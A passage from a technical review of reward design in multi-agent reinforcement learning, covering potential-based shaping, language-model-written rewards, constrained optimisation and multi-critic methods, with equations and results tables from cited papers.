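$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tF(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agents' actions cannot affect the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) states, equivalently, that each action value shifts by an amount that doesn't depend on the action.

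The guarantee holds only if the potential depends on the state alone and shaping uses the same discount factor as learning. *SAT-MARL* (2020) broke the second condition by using a discount of 1.0 for shaping and 0.95 for most of the learning, and reported a negligible practical effect. For games with several players, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged and that any other form of shaping can change them in some games. *ARMS* (2026) gives another sufficient condition for deterministic environments, which is that the new reward ranks trajectories in the same order as the old one for each agent when the other agents' policies are held fixed.

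This guarantee also limits how much shaping can help a team stuck in a bad equilibrium. Shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same constant, so the exact policy gradient does not change. In the one-step lifting game, shaping adds the same reward to every joint action, so four agents that start at $p=0.5$ still learn to collect, which reweighting could have prevented.

Shaping can help when the gradient points the right way but the agents estimate it poorly. Adding $F$ to the reward in the temporal-difference error gives

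$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\big[V(s_{t+1})+\Phi(s_{t+1})\big]-\big[V(s_t)+\Phi(s_t)\big]$$

This is the error of a critic whose predictions already include $\Phi$, so the potential shapes the critic's initial predictions. If it is well chosen, actions that prepare a joint success can earn credit before that success becomes common, but a poor potential makes the initial predictions worse. *SAT-MARL* accordingly notes that shaping can raise or lower a team's performance without changing the equilibria.

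Bonuses that are not potential-based can change what the team learns. In *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025) trained three marines in StarCraft with a true reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. That reward alone was too rare to learn from, so they added an assistance reward for damage dealt, which gives no credit for staying alive. Teams trained on the two rewards added together, with or without a tuned weighting, won about half their battles. When they instead trained a separate policy for each reward, with a controller that learned from wins alone which policy to use, the win rate came close to 100 per cent. The paper does not report which weights were tried, so a better weight might have raised the combined reward's win rate. Still, the result shows that adding a useful but incomplete reward can limit how well a team performs.

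Another option is to phase out the extra reward. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes a method that shrinks the shaping weight to zero during training, so the team ends up training on the original reward. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a system in which a language model directs other agents, did the same with their auxiliary rewards, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). That review found no system that automatically adjusted its weights based on gradient sizes or the variance of each reward.

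### Letting language models write the rewards

Finding good weights by hand takes many training runs, and since 2025 several groups have used language models instead. *CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) used them to split a two-robot task into stages, write a reward for each stage, and revise the reward when training failed. In one task, a four-legged robot climbs a seesaw to a platform while its partner holds the seesaw steady. In a failed run, the climber reached only about 1.1 metres of the 1.3 it needed. Its reward gave up to 3 points for progress and 2 for height, plus terms for alignment, spacing, the partner's position and final success, all divided by 23.

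According to a model's review of this run, progress and height were "drowned in the many small terms". Its recommendations were to raise their weights to 20–30 and 10–15 respectively, and to shrink or remove the alignment and spacing terms. The review also attributed the problem to the division by 23, which is less convincing because a common divisor doesn't change the ratios between terms, and PPO's advantage normalisation cancels most of its effect.

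The shape of a reward can matter more than its weight. In another task, two robot arms had to lift a pot 5 centimetres but never got that high with the original reward. They reached the required height after a revision that increased the lifting weight from 80 to 200, cut the balance weight from 2 to 1, and used the height itself in place of its square. If the old lifting term was simply 80 times the squared height in metres, it was worth 0.2 points at the target height, and the new one was worth 10. The larger weight accounts for a factor of 2.5 and the removal of the square for a factor of 20. Balance was probably the easy reward here, since a pot standing on a table is already level.

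In the final tests, Choi and colleagues averaged the best three of five trials. Their full method succeeded in 94.7 per cent of pot lifts and 59.3 per cent of seesaw runs. Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model writes and refines reward code without stages, succeeded in 41.3 and 15.0 per cent. But when they trained robots from scratch on the full method's final rewards, success fell to 8.0 and 24.7 per cent. Better rewards alone therefore explain only part of the gain on these tasks.

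In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) kept the training procedure fixed and changed only the reward. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups. A language model wrote four reward-shaping programs in each of two generations. They trained a team on each program with MAPPO, and the search selected programs by the return from deliveries alone. The baseline was MAPPO with only the delivery reward.

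| Kitchen layout | Return, baseline | Return, second generation | Deliveries, baseline | Deliveries, second generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 188 | 7.40 | 9.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 103 | 1.60 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 153 | 0.15 | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 381 | 11.55 | 19.05 |

Urgun and Gungor also measured coordination. The statistical dependence between the two cooks' actions rose in all four layouts. The correlation between their shaping rewards rose in three, and in Forced Coordination the shaping rewards became more evenly divided. The last two measures describe the reward program more than the cooks' behaviour. The cooks' actions could also be dependent because they block each other in a corridor. The deliveries in Forced Coordination are stronger evidence of coordination, because a counter separates the cooks and every soup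 requires them to pass items across it. Since the baseline had no shaping, the experiment does not show that a language model chooses better weights than a careful engineer.

A common objection to tuned weights is that they have to be searched for again whenever the task or team changes. Su, Sun and Yu (2026) say in *The End of Reward Engineering* that hand-tuned weights often fail when the mix of agents shifts. Urgun (2026) tested in *GARDEN* whether one reward program could still work after such changes. A language model developed one program on three Overcooked layouts and another on three battles, with teams of five to eight, in SMAX, a combat simulator modelled on StarCraft. Urgun then froze both programs and used them to train new MAPPO teams on other layouts and on battles with ten allied units. The baseline was each environment's built-in reward, which already includes shaping, and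 every condition had ten random seeds.

With the frozen program, returns were 58.2 per cent higher in Forced Coordination and 52.5 per cent higher in Counter Circuit, another kitchen. Win rates rose from 27.3 to 96.1 per cent for ten marines against eleven, and from 74.6 to 83.6 per cent in battles between randomly composed teams of ten. *GARDEN* reports only returns and win rates, with no separate measure of coordination.

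The large gain against eleven marines may partly reflect a weak baseline. Yu and colleagues report median win rates of 96.9 per cent for MAPPO on the StarCraft map with the same line-up, though in a different simulator and with up to twice as many training steps. Urgun also ran only one reward search per method, so the 10 seeds don't show how much the results would vary if the language model repeated the search. Still, the programs carried over to new layouts and larger teams without retuning, which weakens the objection for closely related tasks.

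Weights can also change within a single training run. In *LLM-ALSO*, Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026) build a potential from weighted components such as approaching food, dividing up targets and being ready to collect together. At set points in training, a language model proposes new weights. Short trial runs compare each proposal with a copy of the team that keeps its existing weights, and the main run adopts a proposal only if it does better. Wu and colleagues report better results than with fixed shaping on five foraging tasks with two or three agents. They do not claim the usual guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, because their potentials may depend on events earlier in the episode.

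All these searches use a trusted measure of success, such as soups delivered, battles won or a pot lifted level, to find the reward that best trains agents toward a goal the designer has already chosen. The escort team has no such measure until someone decides how much formation matters relative to distance. Describing the goal in words does not avoid that decision because, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, an instruction to cooperate can be interpreted in many ways, and different models may turn it into different rewards.

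### Setting a minimum level of coordination

A designer who cannot say what formation is worth may still know how much of it is enough. The task then becomes a constrained problem, in which the team maximises its main return $V_0$ while the return from coordination $V_1$ stays above a threshold. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

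$$\max_\pi V_0^\pi(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_1^\pi(s_0)\ge\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

where $c$ is the required reward per step. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ turns the constraint into a weighted term:

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=V_0^\pi(s_0)+\lambda\Big(V_1^\pi(s_0)-\frac{c}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

After each episode, training compares the measured coordination reward $\hat V_1$ with the threshold and updates the multiplier, keeping it between 0 and a maximum:

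$$\lambda\leftarrow\text{clip}\big(\lambda-\eta(\hat V_1-c),\,0,\,\lambda_{\max}\big)$$

Suppose the escort team must average at least −0.2 on formation but averages −0.6. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, the formation weight rises by 0.04 after that episode, and it falls once the team does better than required. If the designer later doubles the distance reward, the formation weight can adjust without a new search. A larger team may still need a new threshold, because eight drones may not be able to hold a formation that three can.

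Because the constraint applies to an average, a team can satisfy it while behaving differently from one episode to the next. If the three escort policies from the earlier example must have an average formation reward of at least −0.6, the team can fly in good formation in three episodes out of eight and ignore formation in the other five. Its average distance reward is then −0.4, better than the −0.55 of the steady compromise. A designer who needs good formation in every episode has to apply the constraint to each episode.

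Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested their method on Spread with 3 to 10 agents. The main reward was for covering landmarks and the constraint limited collisions, so the experiment tests avoidance more than active teamwork. Their network has two value outputs for each pair of agents, one for coverage and one for collisions, so it is an example of constraints but not of a single critic. Agents exchange messages to choose joint actions that suit all the pairs. In the table below, the rows for MAPPO and for deep coordination graphs, an earlier message-passing method without constraints, show the setting with the highest coverage.

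| Agents | Method | Landmarks covered | Colliding pairs per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Constrained method, $\lambda=0$ | 47.6% | 0.0055 |
| 3 | Constrained method, $\lambda=0.2$ | 46.2% | 0.0037 |
| 3 | Deep coordination graphs | 24.2% | 0.0322 |
| 3 | MAPPO | 10.9% | 0.0084 |
| 10 | Constrained method, $\lambda=0.2$ | 27.6% | 0.1074 |
| 10 | Constrained method, $\lambda=1$ | 21.8% | 0.0534 |
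| 10 | Deep coordination graphs | 22.4% | 0.2272 |
| 10 | MAPPO | 17.4% | 0.0387 |

With three agents, the method was far ahead even at $\lambda=0$, where collisions have no weight in choosing actions. Most of its lead must therefore come from something other than the multiplier, such as the message passing or the rewards for each agent's own contribution to coverage. MAPPO with a Lagrange multiplier covered about 10 per cent of landmarks, much like ordinary MAPPO. With ten agents, the multiplier had a clearer effect. Raising it from 0.2 to 1 halved collisions but cut coverage by about 6 percentage points. At this size, MAPPO had fewer collisions than the constrained method at $\lambda=1$ and more coverage than it at $\lambda=2$ (12.2 per cent), although Amaya-Corredor and colleagues say their method dominates every baseline. All these figures average only two seeds.

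The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a multiplier can find the right weight by itself. The threshold allowed no collisions, so the measured reward could never exceed it and the update could never lower $\lambda$. The threshold also violates an assumption of the method's convergence proof, which requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with a margin. For the reported results, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues set $\lambda$ by hand after training and tried a range of values.

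## The case for one critic per kind of reward

Even with well-chosen weights, a single critic can fail to learn the effect of a small reward when it is added to a large one. The alternative is to train a separate critic for each reward source and combine their estimates only when updating the actor.

### Why one reward is easier to predict than several

Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) developed an influential version of this idea in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that each reward source usually depends on only a few features of the state, so a network can learn the value of one source more easily than the value of the total reward. Their method has no actor; it learns an action value $Q_k(s,a)$ for each source $k$ and takes the action with the largest sum $\sum_k Q_k(s,a)$.

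In one test, a single agent collects fruit on a grid of 100 squares. Five fruits, each worth 1, appear at ten possible locations. The value of the total reward depends on the agent's position and on which fruits remain, giving 63,800 combinations. If each location is treated as a separate reward source, its value depends only on the agent's position and whether that location's fruit remains, giving 200 combinations. On an identical network, learning these values separately led to clearly better play than DQN, a standard method that learns one value for the total reward. Play improved again when each value received only the inputs relevant to it, whereas DQN got worse on the same restructured network.

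The method also scored 25,304 points in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 2,423 for A3C, a standard actor-critic method. This result is harder to interpret because the system also used purpose-built exploration and a separate value function for each map location.

In an earlier version of the system, touching a ghost carried a penalty of 1,000 in training, while a pellet was worth 10. The score climbed to about 10,000 and then fell. When only a few pellets remained, the values for avoiding ghosts outweighed the values for eating, and the agent had trouble finishing levels. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the combined point-earning values to between 0 and 1 and cutting the ghost weight to −10. One reward can therefore still dominate when its value is learned separately, because the system then adds the values together.

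### One next action for every reward

The original update has a flaw. The learning target for source $k$ is

$$y_k=r_k+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_k(s',a')$$

so each value assumes that the agent's next action will be the best one for that source alone. Suppose a robot can go to a depot, where it earns 6 from each of two sources, or to a junction. At the junction it can turn left for 10 from one source or right for 10 from the other. Ignoring discounting, one value assumes a left turn and the other a right turn, so together they put the junction at 20. The robot goes there and earns 10, although the depot would have given it 12.

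Van Seijen and colleagues accepted this error to get values that are easy to learn. They also tried a different target, the value of each source if the agent acted at random from then on. These values add up correctly because they are all calculated for the same behaviour, and they worked best in the fruit task.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, set the original update beside the one in RD², a method from 2020 that corrects it. RD² picks one next action for all the sources:

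$$y_k=r_k+\gamma\,Q_k(s',a^*),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_jQ_j(s',a')$$

Now the junction is worth 10 and the robot goes to the depot. Summing the targets over all sources gives $r+\gamma\max_{a'}\sum_jQ_j(s',a')$, which is the ordinary Q-learning target for the total reward. Zhang and colleagues choose the next action the same way in their method, and they prove that repeated exact updates make its expected total return converge to the optimal value. Their method outperformed the Hybrid Reward Architecture on Atari games, but it also learns how the returns from different sources vary together, so the correction may explain only part of the gain.

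The correction removes some of the simplicity that motivated the split. When a fruit's value reflects the route the agent actually takes, it depends on where the other fruits are, because their positions determine when the agent reaches that fruit.

PPO critics don't have this flaw because they learn from the rewards that followed the actor's own actions. But splitting them by reward only partly simplifies what each one has to predict. A formation critic for the escort drones has to predict formation rewards while the drones also chase the target, so it must still account for the target's position.

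### A team critic and a private critic

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) used separate critics for the team and individual rewards of simulated bodyguards protecting a VIP. The team reward is a penalty that grows with the threat bystanders pose to the VIP, given where the bodyguards stand. Each bodyguard's individual reward is 0 while it keeps an acceptable distance from the VIP and −1 otherwise. Since the individual reward is purely a penalty, giving it its own critic separates each agent's penalties from the team's task.

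Their method, DE-MADDPG, builds on MADDPG. Its actors output one definite action instead of probabilities, and its critics take actions as input. The slope of a critic's estimate with respect to an action then shows which way to change that action. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents act, and a replay buffer stores their observations, actions, team reward and individual rewards.
2. A global critic $Q^g$, shared by the whole team, receives all the observations and actions and learns to predict the team reward.
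3. Each agent's local critic $Q_i$ receives only that agent's observation and action and learns to predict its individual reward.
4. Each actor moves in the direction given by the sum of the two slopes.

The actor update for agent $i$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J=\mathbb E\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\pi_i(o_i)\,\big(\nabla_{a_i}Q^g(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)+\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(o_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

Both critics take their next actions from slowly updated copies of the current actors, so they evaluate the same behaviour.

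The experiments used four bodyguards, ten bystanders and eight random seeds. The main baseline, MADDPG, learned from a weighted blend of the two rewards, $\alpha r_{\text{team}}+(1-\alpha)r_{\text{own}}$. In addition to separate critics, the full version of DE-MADDPG trains twin global critics, using the lower estimate to limit overestimation, and replays informative experience more often. In the table, the best possible return is 0.

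| Scenario | Team return, MADDPG | Team return, separate critics | Team return, full version | Individual return, MADDPG | Individual return, separate critics | Individual return, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall | −7.59 | −6.27 | −4.87 | −1.44 | −0.30 | −0.41 |
| Random landmarks | −7.67 | −6.34 | −4.43 | −1.46 | −0.22 | −0.15 |
| Street | −3.43 | −2.66 | −2.13 | −1.23 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
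| Single attacker | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.31 | −0.11 |

Sheikh and Bölöni report that the full version improved results by 55 per cent in the mall and 73 per cent with random landmarks, but they express the improvement as a percentage of the smaller penalty. In the first three scenarios, the separate critics alone reduced the team penalty by 17 to 22 per cent relative to MADDPG's, and the full version reduced it by 36 to 42 per cent. The other two techniques therefore account for roughly half of the gain.

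The separate critics had a larger effect on the individual reward, cutting the penalty by 79 to 85 per cent in the same scenarios. Keeping a distance from one person is an easy task with frequent feedback, yet agents trained on the blended reward did it badly. This fits the argument about features, because a local critic takes only its own agent's data as input, whereas each MADDPG critic has to extract the relevant distance from the observations and actions of the whole team.

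However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the critic, because the two methods may have been optimising different mixtures of the rewards. Sheikh and Bölöni count the removal of $\alpha$ as an advantage, but adding the two slopes with equal weight is also a choice of weighting.

Splitting the critic also saved parameters in DE-MADDPG. In MADDPG, every agent's critic grows with the team, so the critics' total size grows with the square of the number of agents. DE-MADDPG has only one critic that grows with the team, and it uses as many critic parameters for 25 agents as MADDPG does for 10. Sheikh and Bölöni trained only teams of four, so they did not test how well larger teams perform.

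### Two policies for each agent

Both critics in DE-MADDPG train the same actor, which learns to maximise the sum of the two rewards. If the individual reward leads away from the team's goal, predicting it more accurately does not help. *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces IRAT, a method that gives each agent two policies, each with its own critic. The individual policy learns from the agent's own frequent reward and collects all the training data. The team policy learns from the rare team reward using the same data, and the agents use only this policy after training.

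The team policy has to learn from actions that another policy chose. Its objective resembles PPO's, but the ratio $\hat\rho$ divides the team policy's probability of an action by the probability that the individual policy gave it when collecting the data:

$$\hat J=\mathbb E\big[\min\big(\hat\rho\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\hat\rho,1-\zeta,1+\zeta)\hat A\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i,\hat\pi_i)\big]$$

Here $\hat A$ is the advantage for the team reward, and the KL divergence measures the difference between the individual policy $\pi_i$ and the team policy $\hat\pi_i$. Without the KL penalty, the two policies could differ so much at the start that the clip would remove most of the learning signal. The individual policy has a similar penalty with weight $\alpha$. In one task, $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0 over 2 million steps while $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. The team policy therefore imitates the individual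 policy at first, and the individual policy later moves towards the team policy. A further clip limits updates that would make the two policies differ more.

Wang and colleagues compared IRAT with several alternatives, including a single policy trained on the summed reward and one with two critics whose advantages they added. In a hunting task, five agents chase two prey, and the team earns 20 only when at least two agents hit the same prey. The individual reward for getting close helps in this task. The two-critic policy did better than the summed reward but worse than training on the individual reward alone, and IRAT did best. Most of the other methods improved when a positive bonus for closeness replaced a penalty for distance, even though both encourage the same behaviour.

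In another task, the individual reward is misleading. Four agents look for two landmarks, and at least two must reach a landmark together to discover it, which gives the team a reward of 10. Each agent is penalized for its distance to the nearest undiscovered landmark. When the team discovers one, the nearest remaining landmark is farther away and the penalty jumps, so agents tend to get stuck where they are. The policy with two critics found one landmark per episode. IRAT earned a higher team reward, and its individual reward fell late in training as the agents learned to accept the penalty.

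In a third task, the rewards conflict directly. Three agents must reach a landmark at the same time, but it is smaller than they are, so they cannot all reach it without colliding. Each collision lowers their individual reward. The policy with two critics improved somewhat and then got worse, while IRAT ended with a much higher team reward than any alternative.

Wang and colleagues also trained four football players against a scripted team for 50 million steps. The team reward was 1 for a goal, and individual rewards covered passing, shooting, position and possession. IRAT reached six goals per game within 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. Training on goals alone eventually matched IRAT, but training with two critics or on the summed reward levelled off lower. So a policy with separate critics can learn quickly from extra rewards and still end up worse than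 one trained without them. The football scores are weak evidence of teamwork, though, because the players trained by every method learned to dribble into the box and shoot instead of relying on passes.

IRAT also requires tuning. The designer has to choose schedules for the penalties and clips instead of a weight between the two rewards, and Wang and colleagues used different schedules for different tasks.

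### Recent evidence from single robots

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 compared multi-critic PPO with a single critic in robotics. Each policy controlled one robot, so the experiments are evidence about learning from mixed rewards, not about coordination between agents.

Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, trained a four-legged robot to walk while moving the end of its arm along a set path. One critic predicted rewards for walking, another for arm control, and a third for the timing of the feet. The actor's update used the sum of the normalised advantages:

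$$\hat A=\sum_k\frac{\hat A_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

When either the walking rewards or the arm rewards were multiplied by 5 or 10, the robot with one critic learned only the task with the enlarged reward. With three critics, it learned both tasks, and the scaling made little difference.

The second result follows almost directly from the formula, because multiplying a reward source by 10 multiplies both its advantage and that advantage's standard deviation by 10, and the factor cancels. The experiment shows that per-source normalisation protects against badly scaled rewards, but it is weaker evidence that three critics would outperform one critic with well-chosen weights.

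Liu, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning*, came closer to that comparison. They trained a four-legged robot to ride a skateboard, with separate critics for gliding, pushing, and the smooth, safe movement needed on real hardware. One baseline used a single critic with the original reward weights, and another used a single critic with reward weights adjusted to reflect the weights the main method gave its advantages. The success rates on the physical robot, averaged over six conditions, were 90 per cent with three critics, 70 per cent with one critic and adjusted weights, and 40 per cent with one critic and the original weights.

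Changing the weights alone therefore closed 30 of the 50 percentage points between the worst and best methods. The remaining 20 points are uncertain because the paper gives both five and ten as the number of trials per condition. With five, the difference is between 27 and 21 successes out of 30 trials each, which chance could plausibly produce.

The strongest evidence for the critics themselves is from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *PUMA*, who taught a four-legged robot to kick off sloping walls to cross gaps and climb platforms. Their critics predicted rewards for following speed commands, for placing the feet well, and for smooth movement. One of the foot-placement rewards is paid only when both front feet are close to their targets at once, so it is rare early in training. Unlike the other two groups, they applied the weights first and normalised only the total:

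$$\hat A=\frac{\sum_k w_k\hat A_k-\mu}{\sigma}$$

This does not change the designer's weighting of the sources, so normalisation cannot explain an improvement over a single critic trained on the same weighted rewards. The table gives success rates over 1,000 simulated trials.

| Terrain | Three critics | One critic |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping stones | 98.7% | 96.8% |
| Gap, 60° wall | 98.6% | 90.9% |
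| Gap, 80° wall | 96.2% | 45.7% |
| Platform, 60° wall | 96.8% | 89.0% |
| Platform, 80° wall | 94.7% | 19.9% |

The physical robot trained with three critics succeeded in all ten attempts at the gap with the steeper wall and in eight of ten at the steeper platform. When trained with one critic, it failed every attempt at both. The single-critic robot also earned little of the foot-placement reward during training, as one would expect if its critic had missed a small, rare reward.

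Wang and colleagues also point to a lower and steadier prediction error. This is weaker support, since a critic that predicts only part of the reward can have a smaller error simply because its targets are smaller. Three networks may also have more capacity than one, so a single critic as large as all three combined would be a useful control. The large differences on steep walls suggest that summed critics can change what a robot learns in practice, whether or not they alter the actor's expected gradient.

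### Different time horizons and visible failures

Separate critics let the designer choose how far ahead each reward should count. A single critic applies one discount factor to the whole sum. With a value estimate for each source, the objective can be

$$J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_k w_k\sum_t\gamma_k^{\,t}\,r^k_t\Big]$$

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever et al., 2019) used this objective in simulated two-against-two football. Players received rewards for goals, moving the ball towards the opponents' goal and running towards the ball, and a penalty for conceding. They chose a new action every 0.05 seconds. A discount factor of 0.9 would give a reward an effective horizon of about 10 steps, or half a second, while 0.995 would extend it to about 10 seconds.

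A population of 32 agents trained together, and weaker agents periodically copied stronger ones with small changes to their reward weights and discount factors. The discount factors for goals, conceded goals and moving the ball forward rose during training, while the one for running towards the ball fell. This makes sense because running to the ball is rewarded immediately, whereas a good pass may lead to a goal much later.

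Using separate values and discounts had a mixed effect on performance. Agents with them reached an average lead of 0.2 goals against a fixed set of opponents after 15 billion steps, while otherwise similar agents took 35 billion. Their final results against those opponents were worse, but they had the highest rating in a tournament among all the trained agents. Different discounts also change the objective. An escort team with a short horizon for formation would have little reason to prepare for a tight turn several seconds away.

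A separate estimate for each reward makes failures easier to see. Liu and colleagues displayed each player's values during matches. The values for running to the ball and moving it forward were largest at first, and those for scoring and conceding took over once one team had a clear advantage. For the escort drones, a useful check is the share of variance in each source's returns that its critic explains:

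$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G^k-V^k)}{\mathrm{Var}(G^k)}$$

A single critic can score high on the total return without having learned anything about the formation reward, but a separate formation critic that had learned nothing would score about zero.

Separate critics also help when the weights change during training, as they do with a Lagrange multiplier. A single critic has to relearn the total value each time the multiplier changes. With separate task and cost critics, the algorithm can immediately compute the new total by applying the new weight to the existing estimates, though both critics still have to be updated as the policy changes.

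### Grouping the rewards and paying for the critics

Robots often have a dozen or more reward terms, so designers usually give each critic a group of them. One term can then dominate its group, and normalising the group's advantage does not correct this imbalance. For example, Elanjimattathil Vijayan and colleagues put a penalty of 400 for ending an episode early in the same group as a reward of weight 0.1 for keeping the body level. They gave foot timing its own group because its rewards are relatively sparse. Separating rewards this way requires the designer to know in advance which ones the others are likely to outweigh.

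The extra networks add computation during training but not when the agents run. Van Seijen and colleagues reduced this computation by letting the values share the lower layers of a network. But sharing can bring back part of the original problem, because a reward source with large errors will have the most influence on the shared layers unless the designer rescales each source's targets.

Using a separate critic for each combination of agent and reward source multiplies the number of critics, so the eight escort drones need 16. The drone-fleet method of Alon and Zhou needs fewer because it separates critics by drone but not by reward source.

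## The case for one critic per agent under a shared policy

Splitting critics by reward source leaves credit assignment unsolved, because each critic still combines the results of all the drones. In December 2020, Alon and Zhou proposed using one critic for each drone and one actor for the whole fleet. They argued that an ordinary critic does not show which drone caused a change in the summed reward, so training improves the drones whose rewards are easiest to raise and neglects the others.

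Alon and Zhou chose one actor that sees and controls the whole fleet over a policy that each drone runs on its own observations, because a single network can learn to coordinate the drones without messages between them. Each drone has its own critic, which also takes the full state but learns only from that drone's reward. Unlike DE-MADDPG, the method has no additional critic for a team reward.

### One advantage per drone

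Alon and Zhou compare three versions of PPO. The single-critic version predicts the summed reward and gives every drone the same advantage:

$$\hat A=\sum_i r^i+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

The multi-critic version trains a separate network $V^i$ for each drone and computes an advantage from each:

$$\hat A^i=r^i+\gamma V^i(s')-V^i(s)$$

The hybrid version uses the same advantages, but takes the values from one critic network with $n$ outputs. (The printed formula for the hybrid swaps the current and next values, apparently by mistake.)

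To combine the advantages, the method repeats each one for every component of that drone's action. If an action has $m$ components and $\rho_{i,k}$ is the probability ratio for component $k$ of drone $i$'s action, the actor's objective is

$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb E}\Big[\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\min\big(\rho_{i,k}\hat A^i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,k},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A^i\big)\Big]$$

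Suppose two drones each have a three-component action, and $\gamma=0.9$. Drone 1 receives a reward of 1, and its predicted value rises from 10 to 12. Drone 2 receives nothing, and its predicted value falls from 8 to 7. The separate advantages are

$$\hat A^1=1+0.9\cdot12-10=1.8,\qquad \hat A^2=0+0.9\cdot7-8=-1.7$$

The actor therefore receives the vector (1.8, 1.8, 1.8, −1.7, −1.7, −1.7), which makes drone 1's action more likely and drone 2's less likely. A single critic that predicted the sums correctly would give $1+0.9\cdot19-18=0.1$ for all six components, so training would slightly reinforce both actions.

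The benefit should grow with the size of the team, because separate advantages remove the noise that the other drones add to a summed advantage. If the drones' advantages are independent and equally variable, a drone's own advantage accounts for half the variance of the sum in a team of two, but only 7 per cent in a team of 14.

However, separate critics do not equalise the drones' influence on the actor. If drone 1's rewards and values were ten times larger, its advantage would be 18, and its update would dominate the layers that both drones' actions depend on.

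### When one drone affects another's reward

The same numbers can also lead to a bad update. Suppose drone 1 gained by cutting across drone 2's path, and drone 2 braked to avoid a crash. Cutting across was worth only 0.1 to the team, but training reinforces it with an advantage of 1.8 and discourages the braking with one of −1.7.

For the team's total return, the exact gradient for drone $i$'s action is

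$$\mathbb E\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_i(a^i\mid s)\sum_{j=1}^{n}A^j\Big]$$

where $\pi_i$ is the part of the policy that chooses that action. The multi-critic update keeps only the term with $j=i$. The other terms average to zero if drone $i$'s action has no effect on the other drones' future rewards. Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh (2021), in *Factored Policy Gradients*, prove a general version of this result: an update can leave out any reward that an action does not influence and remain unbiased, but leaving out a reward that it does influence can introduce bias.

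In the lifting game, this bias can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose each agent keeps the reward of 1 for collecting, and a successful lift pays each of the $n$ agents an equal share of $R=6$. An agent trained only on its own reward has the gradient

$$\frac{R}{n}\,p^{\,n-1}-r$$

With three agents at $p=0.5$, this is −0.5, but the gradient of the team reward is +0.5. The agents therefore learn to collect, whereas with the summed reward they would have learned to lift. Giving every agent the full reward of 6 for a lift would restore the original gradient, but the designer has to build that into the individual rewards.

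Railway maintenance is a less artificial example. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Arcieri, Duthé and colleagues, 2026) assigns an agent to each 150-metre section of track and computes each agent's advantage from its own section's costs. In the paper's illustrative price list, renewing one section alone costs 615 units, while renewing two neighbouring sections together costs 490.4 each. An agent that joins its neighbour also saves the neighbour 124.6, so its decision adds only 365.8 to the network's costs. The agent's own reward still favours joint renewal over renewing alone, but by less than the benefit to the team justifies.

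Some bias may be worth accepting in return for less noise. Spooner and colleagues used PPO to train a shared policy to control nine traffic lights. When they excluded rewards from unconnected streets from each light's update, the policy learned faster and performed better in the end than the same policy trained on the global reward. On a larger grid of 12 intersections, performance fell steadily as they added back rewards from more distant lights. A similar compromise for drones would be to credit each drone with its own reward and those of the drones close enough to collide with it.

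### Tests with 2 to 14 drones

Alon and Zhou built a drone simulator with Panda3D, a 3D engine, and Bullet, a physics engine. An action either sets the power of four motors or, in a simpler version, gives a direction in three dimensions. The simulator models gravity and can add wind. They give figures for one task, in which several drones must approach a target without colliding. Starting positions and targets change every episode, and a collision ends the episode.

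Each method usually had eight training sessions of 150,000 episodes at each team size. The table shows the mean aggregated reward and a measure of how evenly the drones earned it, where 1 means every drone earned the same amount.

| Drones | Reward, single critic | Reward, hybrid | Reward, critic per drone | Similarity, single critic | Similarity, hybrid | Similarity, critic per drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
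| 2 | 65.07 | 66.73 | 68.58 | 0.893 | 0.898 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 56.64 | 62.46 | 59.08 | 0.846 | 0.884 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 46.71 | 51.76 | 57.08 | 0.824 | 0.844 | 0.864 |
| 5 | 41.38 | 45.09 | 49.14 | 0.821 | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| 6 | 33.74 | 37.04 | 43.51 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.832 |
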